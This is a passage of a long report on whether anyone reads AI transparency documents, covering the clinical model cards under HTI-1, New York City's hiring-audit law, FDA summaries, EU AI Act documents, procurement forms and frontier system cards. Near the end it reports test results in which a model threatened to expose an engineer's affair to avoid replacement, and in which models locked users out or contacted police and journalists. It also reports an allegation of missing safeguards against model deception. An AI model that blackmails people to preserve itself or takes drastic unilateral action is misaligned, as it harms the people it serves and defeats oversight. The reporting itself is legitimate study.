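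It also argued that the expected benefits had not appeared. When ONC adopted HTI-1, it predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, and that for sepsis alone this could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It had since found no research showing that the attributes had improved hospitals' choices. The other two reasons were complaints from the software companies. They said that competitors outside the certification programme had no such duty, which they called "simply unacceptable", and that the requirements held back innovation.

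The agency also had a political reason. When it adopted HTI-1, it cited two executive orders by President Biden, one on racial equity and one on AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and told agencies to review what they had done under the AI order. So the agency might well have withdrawn the model card requirement even if clinicians had been reading the cards daily.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gives slightly different reasons in the final rule. ONC now states that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

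### The evidence that clinicians did not read the cards

The agency's proposal cites only one source for its statement about clinical users, an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association (2026), the trade group for record software companies. These companies are well placed to know, because their software can record when somebody opens an attribute. But they also bore the cost of the cards and wanted the requirement removed. When ONC issued the final rule, the association said it was pleased that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations. The proposal contains no access logs, surveys or interviews to support the companies' report.

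The agency used better evidence elsewhere in the same document. It cited usage reports from three large software companies to show that clinicians use a feature for combining a patient's medication lists from different sources. According to one report, customers of Epic, a leading record software company, had reconciled 66 million medications, 7 million allergies and 40 million health problems. The reports cover 2024, so they could not have included the source attributes, which reached hospitals in 2025. But they show that companies can count how clinicians use a feature, and that the agency knows where to find those counts. A similar count of opened cards, split by job title, would have done much to settle the question.

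The lack of public evidence is a weak argument because there would have been very little even if hospitals had read every card. Hospitals don't usually publish the minutes of the committees that approve software, and the companies hold the logs. A study of purchases made in the spring of 2025 could hardly have reached a journal by December. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026), whose members work with health data, similarly asked in its comment what literature review or monitoring had led the agency to its conclusion, and pointed out that hospitals had used the cards for less than a year.

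The agency nevertheless called its earlier belief that the attributes would help organisations and professionals "incorrect", when "unproven" would have been fair. Its complaint about the missing benefits is stronger. A regulator that justifies a rule with billions of dollars in savings should eventually be able to point to some of them, though one year was too short to expect that.

Clinicians probably rarely opened the cards. AMIA, which wanted to keep them, conceded that physicians "may not always access the information". Even when Kim and colleagues showed physicians extra information in an experiment, it made no significant difference to the physicians' stated decisions.

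A nurse who receives a sepsis alert is in much the same position as RepairSort's dispatcher. Somebody else chose the tool months ago, and the nurse has to decide within minutes what to do about one patient. Most of the 31 attributes, such as who funded the tool or how often the company updates it, don't help the nurse decide whether to call a doctor. A warning that the developer never tested the tool on pregnant women might help if the patient is pregnant, but the nurse would have to stop and look for it among 30 other items.

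Physicians say they want such information. AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey, published in February 2025, in which 78% of physicians rated information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored as useful. The same share wanted clear explanations of how the tool reaches its decisions, 72% wanted performance and validation data, and 70% wanted examples of use. These answers are weak evidence of what physicians read, for the same reason as the stated preferences in the interview studies. The percentages are also too close together to help anyone decide which fields to keep.

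An unread card could also affect behaviour just by being available. AMIA's physician members told it that they wouldn't trust a tool without at least the opportunity to see how the developer had trained it. That effect isn't necessarily good, because a clinician who is reassured by a card they haven't read will trust a bad tool as readily as a good one.

A card written for clinicians might have done better. *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-page label for a sepsis model at Duke University's hospitals. The label summarises how the model works and performs, with separate sections for directions and warnings, like a medicine leaflet. It came out of discussions among developers, clinicians and regulatory specialists. The paper proposes the label but does not test whether clinicians read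 it or act differently because of it. HTI-1 required information on much the same subjects, but in far more detail and in one set of entries for all readers.

### The objection that committees were the real readers

Most commenters wanted to keep the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some objected that the agency had looked for readers in the wrong place. AMIA wrote that transparency generally serves a health system's AI governance process, in which a committee decides which tools to adopt and how staff should use them. The Regulatory Review argues that the cards were intended for procurement officers, compliance leads and quality committees, and not mainly for clinicians at the bedside.

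ONC's own guidance doesn't entirely support that history. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software companies to "show me the source attributes!" According to the proposal, the original assumption was that the attributes would help both organisations and professionals decide whether to adopt or use a tool. The agency had promised benefits to both groups, but its only specific evidence of failure concerned clinicians at work.

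Other groups made similar points. The LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026), which represents long-term care organisations, asked ONC to retain AI model cards for "algorithm governance and safety". Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that the Medical Group Management Association, which represents medical practices, feared that without a common set of facts about each tool, practices would have to do more of the evaluation themselves and take on more legal risk.

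The most detailed objection came from Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, in a letter for the California Department of Justice (2026). In August 2022 Bonta's office began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in commercial decision tools. Many replied that they relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how sellers had built their models, and some said the sellers kept important information secret. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

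This is good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but weaker evidence that they would use it, because the inquiry began more than two years before the cards arrived, and a hospital that accepts a seller's assurance may accept a seller's card just as easily. Bonta also wrote that providers had told the office they needed understandable and comprehensive information from software companies. This suggests that some providers wanted such information, but it doesn't show whether anyone opened the cards.

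Bonta's letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents to a CHAI survey rated transparency as important, with especially strong support for disclosing limitations, risks and tests for bias. Thirty-six health systems had adopted CHAI's voluntary model card. However, the respondents were members of a group that promotes such cards, and adopting a card is only the first step toward using it in decisions.

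A stronger part of Bonta's argument concerns the source attributes that listed a decision tool's use of race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs. A section of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids health care providers to discriminate against patients, and the regulations require them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use such inputs. A compliance officer therefore had a legal reason to look for this information and could find it on the card.

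That makes ONC's reply in the final rule less convincing. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency acknowledged the value of transparency but left the safety of algorithms to the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Many decision tools inside hospital records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and AMIA notes that FDA guidance from 2026 narrows that review further. That leaves only the nondiscrimination rule for those tools. It makes hospitals responsible, and they will find it harder to comply without the list of inputs. They can still ask the company for the list, but the company no longer has to supply it to keep its certification.

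A list of inputs can also mislead. Bonta describes a tool that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The tool predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Because Black patients had less access to care, their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, so the tool gave them lower scores. Race was not an input, so a reader who checked only for that would have been reassured. To spot the problem, the reader would have had to look at the tool's output, a prediction of cost, and ask whether cost reflects illness equally well in both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues established that it didn't by comparing the scores with patients' health records.

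### What a committee could learn from a vendor's document

The best-known case of a model performing worse than its vendor reported involves sepsis, the condition for which ONC had predicted the largest savings. Epic supplied hospitals with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and its documentation listed an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

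*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the curve of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

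A committee that carefully read and trusted Epic's document would have approved a model that performed much worse in Michigan than the figures suggested. Epic objected that the study left out the adjustments a hospital should make before using the model. If those adjustments are necessary, a committee needs to know about them as much as it needs the accuracy figure. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model.

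The document's performance field was still useful to Wong and colleagues, who tested the model against the range published there. Without that range, 0.63 would have been disappointing, but nobody could have said that the model fell short of its developer's claim.

HTI-1 might have helped a committee in the same position, since it required developers to list results on outside data separately from results on their own data. If a developer had no outside results, the software would have had to indicate that. A committee that saw "not available" beside external validation would have had a good reason to run its own test before switching on the alert.

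Epic's earlier documents often left out such information. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared the documentation for 12 Epic models with 15 published guidelines on what developers should report. The guidelines contained 220 different items, and a typical Epic document covered about 40% of those that applied. The missing items included information that a hospital would need to judge whether a model was reliable and fair. Nobody should expect a vendor to cover all 220 items, since the guidelines had different purposes. When these documents were written, Epic could choose what to include, as it can again from 28 December.

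Not every hospital can make up for a poor document by testing the tool itself. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% got models from the company that supplied their record software, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals that had healthy finances or belonged to larger systems were more likely to have made these checks.

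The other 39% ran no accuracy tests of their own, so they depended on what the vendor told them. They had the most to gain from a good card but may also have had the fewest people able to interpret one, because a hospital that can't spare an analyst to run a test may not have anyone who understands measures such as the area under the curve. The survey took place before the cards existed and asked about evaluation rather than documents, so it doesn't show how many of these hospitals read vendors' material. A large teaching hospital with its own data scientists might read the card closely and then rely on its own test, in which case the card would have made the least difference to the hospitals that read it most carefully.

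### Whether committees used the cards

AMIA reports that health systems request and review model cards from current and prospective vendors when they consider adopting AI. A governance handbook, *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, requires vendors to include the source attributes when they submit a clinical AI tool. CHAI's *Health AI Nutrition Label Advances* (2025) describes committees having to work through highly technical material and marketing presentations early in a purchase, and offers CHAI's card as a remedy.

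CHAI has an interest in that remedy. A handbook on a personal website shows only what its author thinks committees should do. Even if the item were required, a coordinator could confirm that the vendor has supplied all 31 attributes and file them without reading any. Neither Bonta nor AMIA gives an example of a committee that rejected a tool, limited its use or tested it locally because of information in a source attribute. One documented case would have answered the agency's complaint better than a survey in which 90% of people favour transparency.

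Committees may well have had such cases in 2025 and kept them private. A hospital that rejects a vendor's sepsis alert has little reason to announce it, especially if it will keep buying its other software from that vendor.

Access logs alone wouldn't show whether a committee used the documentation, since a logged visit could reflect a whole committee's discussion or a stray click. Researchers would also need the committee's records of which tools it considered, what it asked vendors, what it decided, and which attributes it mentioned in its reasons. With records from enough hospitals, they could see whether committees ask about external validation when the entry reads "not available", or approve those tools as often as others.

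The end of the requirement offers another way to study this. Record companies had to supply cards for their own tools, while tools from other firms were exempt throughout. If the cards led committees to restrict or test more of the record companies' tools, that effect should shrink after 28 December, while decisions about the other firms' tools should change less. The comparison would be rough, because the two kinds of tool differ in other ways and some outside firms supply cards voluntarily. Any change could also take years to appear. TechTarget quotes a warning from WEDI, an industry group for health data exchange, that developers may leave their products alone at first and drop older features as the products evolve.

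AMIA says companies might keep features that are no longer compulsory but charge extra for them. That would be hardest on small hospitals, which are also less likely to test tools themselves. As AMIA points out, companies have already paid to build the displays and write the first cards, so from now on they would mostly save the cost of keeping the entries up to date. Hospitals could still have access to a card, but it might describe an older version of the tool.

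Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. Hospitals that negotiate may not want all of them. If they insist on external validation and the demographic inputs but give up the funding source for a lower price, their contracts will show which attributes they value. The federal rule could not show this because it required all 31.

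## Audits, public filings and procurement

Governments have ordered companies to publish documents about other kinds of AI, and have also asked for them as customers. Researchers have carefully counted these documents, but there is much less evidence that anyone relied on one. The best evidence comes from city staff deciding what to buy.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers in New York City that use automated tools to score or screen people for jobs and promotions. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and must post the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 a day for a violation, but the law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. The law's supporters expected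 job seekers to use the audits to decide where to apply, and employers to choose fairer tools as a result.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 0.9. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and warrants a closer look.

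In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' audits and notices as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers, notices from 13, and both from only 11.

Many of the others may have obeyed the law. Some employers don't use such tools, and some send the notice only to people who apply. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score outweighs every other criterion. Two employers with the same software can therefore disagree about whether they need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check such answers, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call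 "null compliance".

The students' experience is better evidence about reading. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Fewer than a third of the records they flagged as possible audits were audits, but the researchers had told them to flag anything plausible. None of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. The law doesn't generally require employers to offer a human review instead, so an applicant who dislikes the figures may have no option but to look for another job.

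### What the auditors could get

*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law, many of them auditors. The interviewees' biggest practical problem was getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the records. Some auditors found that non-disclosure agreements between the two blocked access, and one had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get what the audit needed.

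Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex, and a few thought this meant their tool could not be biased. Auditors often guessed these details from names, which the city's rules forbid. One client with no data on sex assumed a 50/50 split. The city also gave little guidance on which records to use, and one auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows that gave "stellar results". The auditor denied doing so, but a reader could not check this from the posted summary.

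According to Wright and colleagues, auditors also told Groves and colleagues about clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This is probably sensible for the employer, because the fine for not posting is at most $547,500 a year, while a posted audit could be evidence in a discrimination case, which can cost much more. One employer in New York posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas and later took it down. Wright and colleagues don't know why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool. Still, the published audits are probably more favourable than the unpublished ones. Employers may have withheld some of the most informative documents because a careful reader, such as an applicant's lawyer, might see them.

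### Which audit figures are usable

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer for *Auditing the Audits*, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 separate audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, but their reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If low ratios occurred at random at a rate of nine in 386, about half of all reports would still contain one, so the two findings are mostly consistent. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, especially if it concerns a small group of applicants.

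The table lists the entries that somebody could use, and the obstacles that Gerchick and colleagues' findings reveal.

| Entry | Who could act on it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio from past applicants | The employer, an applicant's lawyer, a regulator | Often no sign of how many of the applicants were the employer's own |
| Impact ratio from test data | Hardly anyone | Some scores came from a random number generator |
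| Number of applicants of unknown race or sex | Anyone checking how reliable the ratios are | In several audits, more unknown applicants than known ones |
| Date the employer first used the tool | A city inspector | Not found in 86% of audits, though the law requires it |
| Job the tool screens for | An applicant | Not found in 62% of audits; the law does not require it |

About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analyses. An applicant to one of these companies could not tell from the report how the tool had treated that company's applicants.

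A reader can use the number of unknown applicants to work out how wrong a ratio might be. Suppose that in the example above another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, it selected 45 of 150 women, and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If it selected all 50, the ratio rises to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the posted audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The share was 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. A lawyer or regulator could reasonably ask an employer for better data based on those figures, but few job seekers would attempt the calculation.

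### The city as a reader

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has more power over these documents than any other reader. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the reasons included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance.

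A blog post from an IT services firm, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the Comptroller's figures. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but that may be weak evidence that applicants were satisfied, because only three of the Comptroller's 12 test calls reached the right place.

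The city department's reviewers opened the documents and found one problem, while a second reader found 17. Such comparisons, which show how well officials read the documents, are rare. The reviewers may have checked that a page existed without comparing it with the law's list of required items, or they may have interpreted the rules more generously.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires and so gains from stricter enforcement. The law firm WilmerHale's alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more staff, a new data analysis division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. These changes should make the department better at reading audits, and more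 employers may post them as a result.

The law's requirement to publish an audit has already changed some employers' decisions, whether or not anyone reads the audits. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city hadn't brought any cases. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

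### Public summaries of medical devices

Makers of AI medical devices can count on at least one reader, the FDA, which examines their evidence before most of these devices can be sold. The FDA publishes a summary after it makes its decision. Its reviewers work from the company's full application, so the summary is mainly for other readers.

The summaries leave out much of what a hospital would need to judge whether a device suits its patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of devices had no published demographic information about study participants, and 91.3% had no assessment of bias. Where developers did assess bias, they mostly looked at sex and age, and often left out race, body mass index and skin tone. The summaries don't always include everything a company submitted, so the FDA may have seen more than the public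 did. These percentages measure what a buyer can look up, and they don't show that the tests never took place.

There is even less evidence on patient outcomes. A census found that 3 of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 had been tested on patient outcomes (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). It may have missed some studies, because it relied on an automated search of a database of medical papers and on links from the FDA's summaries to registered trials.

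Only researchers' use of these summaries is well documented. They extract data from the summaries in bulk. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, for example, covers every AI device on the FDA's list up to August 2024. Rival manufacturers also have good reason to read the summaries, because the FDA's most common procedure requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the older device's summary is an obvious place to start.

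Hospital buyers are the readers who matter most for patients, but research on them has measured only what the documents contain. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, describe the summaries as among the few regulatory texts that clinical institutions and patient advocates can routinely get. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give outsiders little they can use. A hospital that finds nothing about patients like its own might ask the manufacturer, run a trial or buy the device anyway, and the summaries can't show which of these is common.

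### The EU's three documents

The European Union's AI Act divides documentation among readers more deliberately. Developers of general-purpose models have to prepare three documents.

| Document | Reader | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, training process, data, computing power, energy use, test results |
| Information for downstream companies | Companies building the model into their own products | Capabilities, limitations, acceptable uses, technical requirements, type and origin of training data |
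| Summary of training content | The public | Main sources of training data, on an official template |

Developers of freely licensed open models don't have to prepare the first two documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk, as defined in the Act. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 includes a form that marks who should get each item. For example, authorities can ask for the amount of energy used in training, and downstream companies should get the maximum input size.

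These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can enforce the duties, including by fines, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifications that mainly concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The proposal would delay deadlines and let more of the smaller companies use simpler technical documentation, but it would still require all three documents for general-purpose models.

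The public summary covers the subject that Wan and colleagues found large developers were least open about. Its most likely readers are copyright holders. The template asks developers to list the website domains that supplied the most text, so a large publisher could check for its own domain, but the owner of a small site might not find it listed even if the developer had copied everything on it.

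Anyone can count the public summaries, but the count would again measure only compliance. Outsiders can't count the other two documents because they are confidential. To find out whether those documents affect decisions, researchers would need to know how often the AI Office asks for a file and what it does next, or whether a downstream company has ever rejected a model because of the information it received. Neither kind of record is public, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

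### Registers of government AI

Some governments also publish descriptions of the AI they use. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body writes a short description of a tool for the general public and a longer one that names the supplier and covers the data, the role of human staff and the risks. The standard has been mandatory for central government departments since 2024 and applies to tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee pointed out that the government had published only 33 records by January 2025.

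That is a count of filings, and it doesn't show whether anyone read them. A department publishes a record once a tool is in a pilot or in use, which is too late to inform its own purchase, although another department considering the same supplier could learn from it.

New York City publishes a similar list every year. A city spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the March 2026 edition documented a record number of tools. However, state auditors noted that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A longer list alone doesn't show whether agencies bought more AI or became more honest about it.

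### What vendors tell public buyers

Public buyers can ask vendors for information before signing a contract. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, mostly American state and local governments, wrote the AI FactSheet for this purpose. The form has 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, data, tests and oversight. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

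Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, and most of those named a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another answered the performance question with the time its product saved on writing reports.

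New York's law specifies the calculation for its audits, so almost every audit contains precise ratios, but readers often can't tell which applicants or jobs the ratios describe. By contrast, many vendors leave the numbers out of the FactSheet, which lets them describe the product in their own words.

The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable registry, which gives vendors a reason to treat them as advertising. Some interviewees welcomed the exposure but were also afraid of competitors, and one noted that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that anyone can request it under freedom of information laws. Other vendors couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it. Companies might give fuller answers in the EU's confidential documents, since competitors won't see them, but outsiders won't be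 able to check those answers.

Buyers wanted different information. A finance specialist in a small city didn't care about the technology and asked only "how does it solve the problem?" For that reader, the intended-use answer may be enough. Others wanted to know about training data and the risks to women and people of colour, but the forms mostly didn't provide this information.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works best as the start of a conversation. Some evidence comes from a privacy specialist, who described a vendor that felt safe enough to give an imperfect answer, after which the two sides kept working on the system together. Other examples are the researchers' own suggestions, such as that a buyer could ask what the reviewers do if a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process". The study doesn't report any purchase that changed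 because of an answer on a form. The coalition mainly checks the forms for completeness.

### When an answer changed a purchase

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. One of them, an IT director, had asked a vendor for basic information about how well its model performed. The vendor replied that this was "proprietary". City policy defined that as an unacceptable answer, and the director cancelled the purchase.

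The city had decided in advance what a refusal would mean and had given the director the power to act on it, so the director didn't have to interpret any figures. In other cities, the staff who reviewed AI could object to a purchase but not stop it, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Their forms may have been just as good, and the reviewers may have read them just as carefully.

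In another city, a vendor disclosed the limitations of its autonomous drones. The city bought them and wrote its usage policy to keep staff from flying them where they were inaccurate. This is the best example in the procurement research of disclosed limitations affecting how a system is used, and a study that only recorded whether the city bought the drones would have missed it.

Both stories come from people involved in them, and the researchers found their sample, which leans towards large cities, largely through personal contacts. Johnson and colleagues heard many more stories of vendors that refused to cooperate. Vendors declined to say whether they would train models on the city's data, whether their own training data included copyrighted material, or how accurate a tool was for different demographic groups.

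Vendors' answers didn't always help cities. A privacy specialist whose city asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Staff wanted thresholds, but the guidance for cities generally leaves each city to set its own. Vendors also tested their products on their own private data, so cities couldn't use the figures to compare products. Some cities dealt with this by testing products themselves after buying them. One city had to invent its own measures for a gunshot detection system because the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to get them.

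These cities get most of their AI without anyone filling in a form. Staff can often buy inexpensive tools with a government payment card, sign up for free ones, accept donated ones or join a contract that another government has negotiated. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city bought years ago. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, partly to catch tools acquired outside the formal process. One of them ran its review through the purchasing system that staff already used, so that requests for new software would reach the reviewers even if the person making the request didn't know what a FactSheet was.

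## System cards for frontier models: who reads them and what follows

City buyers can at least ask a vendor to fill in a form written for buyers. A business that builds on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, gets a system card meant for safety researchers, journalists and regulators as well as customers. Some passages in these cards have had visible consequences, but it is much harder to find a business that chose a different model because of something in a card.

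### Longer cards

OpenAI's card for GPT-4 was 60 pages long in March 2023. Anthropic's cards are now several times as long, while Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was very short when it first appeared.

| Card | Published | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | April 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 |
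| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* gives the figure for Opus 4.6, and Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* gives the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At two minutes a page, the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card would take more than ten hours to read. Anthropic published it only two months after the previous card.

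Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers the model's dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity skills, alignment (whether it behaves as its developers and users intend), possible welfare and performance on ordinary tasks. The standard safety tests, such as those that check whether the model refuses harmful requests, are in an appendix that starts on page 218.

OpenAI publishes its system cards as web pages. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes a model that writes software, has short sections on disallowed content, the isolated environment in which the model runs, and how OpenAI trained it not to destroy users' work. Well over three-quarters of the text is about severe risks and the safeguards against them. OpenAI groups these risks under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

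### The blackmail test

The best-known passage in any system card is probably the blackmail test in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When the emails indicated that the replacement shared its values, the model still threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

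News organisations reported this widely, often saying little about the test conditions. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, the model tended to choose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail somebody at work. Reading it that way is much the same mistake the manager made with RepairSort's 94%.

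The passage on blackmail was part of the alignment assessment, and its most visible readers were journalists. Its clearest result was more research. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which ran similar tests on 16 models and found that models from several other companies also resorted to blackmail. Without that finding, buyers might have concluded that a competitor's model was safe. It is unknown whether any business cut off a model's access to email as a result.

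The same card contained a warning that an engineer could act on in an afternoon. If a user seemed to be doing something seriously wrong, and the model had broad access and instructions to take initiative, it sometimes locked the user out of systems or wrote to journalists and the police. Anthropic advised caution with such instructions. Reporters covered this too, mostly as a story about an AI that informs on its users, but deployers needed the advice about which instructions to avoid.

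### A late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a card. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a six-page card in mid-April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager", according to Fortune. Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller technical report.

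On 28 April Google added a mention of outside testers. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, notes in its timeline of the case that neither this version nor the reports that followed by June named the testers or disclosed whether governments were involved. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused Google of breaking its word. They asked for a fixed timeline for future safety reports and, according to Fortune (2025), a clear definition of when a model counts as deployed.

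In response, Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also identified Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, whose names had been missing from its reports. It said the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had received the model only after its release.

In this case, the readers were reporters, campaigners and legislators, and they were concerned with the external testing field. They got an amended card and some names, but the names came in answer to a journalist's questions, so a deployer who read only the card would have missed them.

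The lawmakers complained mainly about the card's date, which anyone can check without reading the card. A missing document is easy to notice and to explain to a newspaper. The complaint was legally weaker than it sounded, because the 2023 promise to publish reports on significant new models set no deadline. Timing may also matter less than the tests themselves, since a company that tests a model before release can still fix what it finds, even if it publishes the results later. That defence doesn't cover the UK institute's tests, which came too late to affect the release.

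Businesses could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks before it had a model card. If they relied on model cards when deciding whether to use a model, we would expect some to have waited for this one. Google's usage figures could show whether they did.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

In California, some of these promises are now legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must follow the framework and may not make misleading statements about compliance. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The report can be part of a system card and covers intended uses, restrictions on use, risk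 assessment results and the role of outside evaluators.

The first public dispute came within weeks, over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released the model on 5 February and announced that it was the first it would treat as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards each level of capability requires. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at the "High" level the framework called for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

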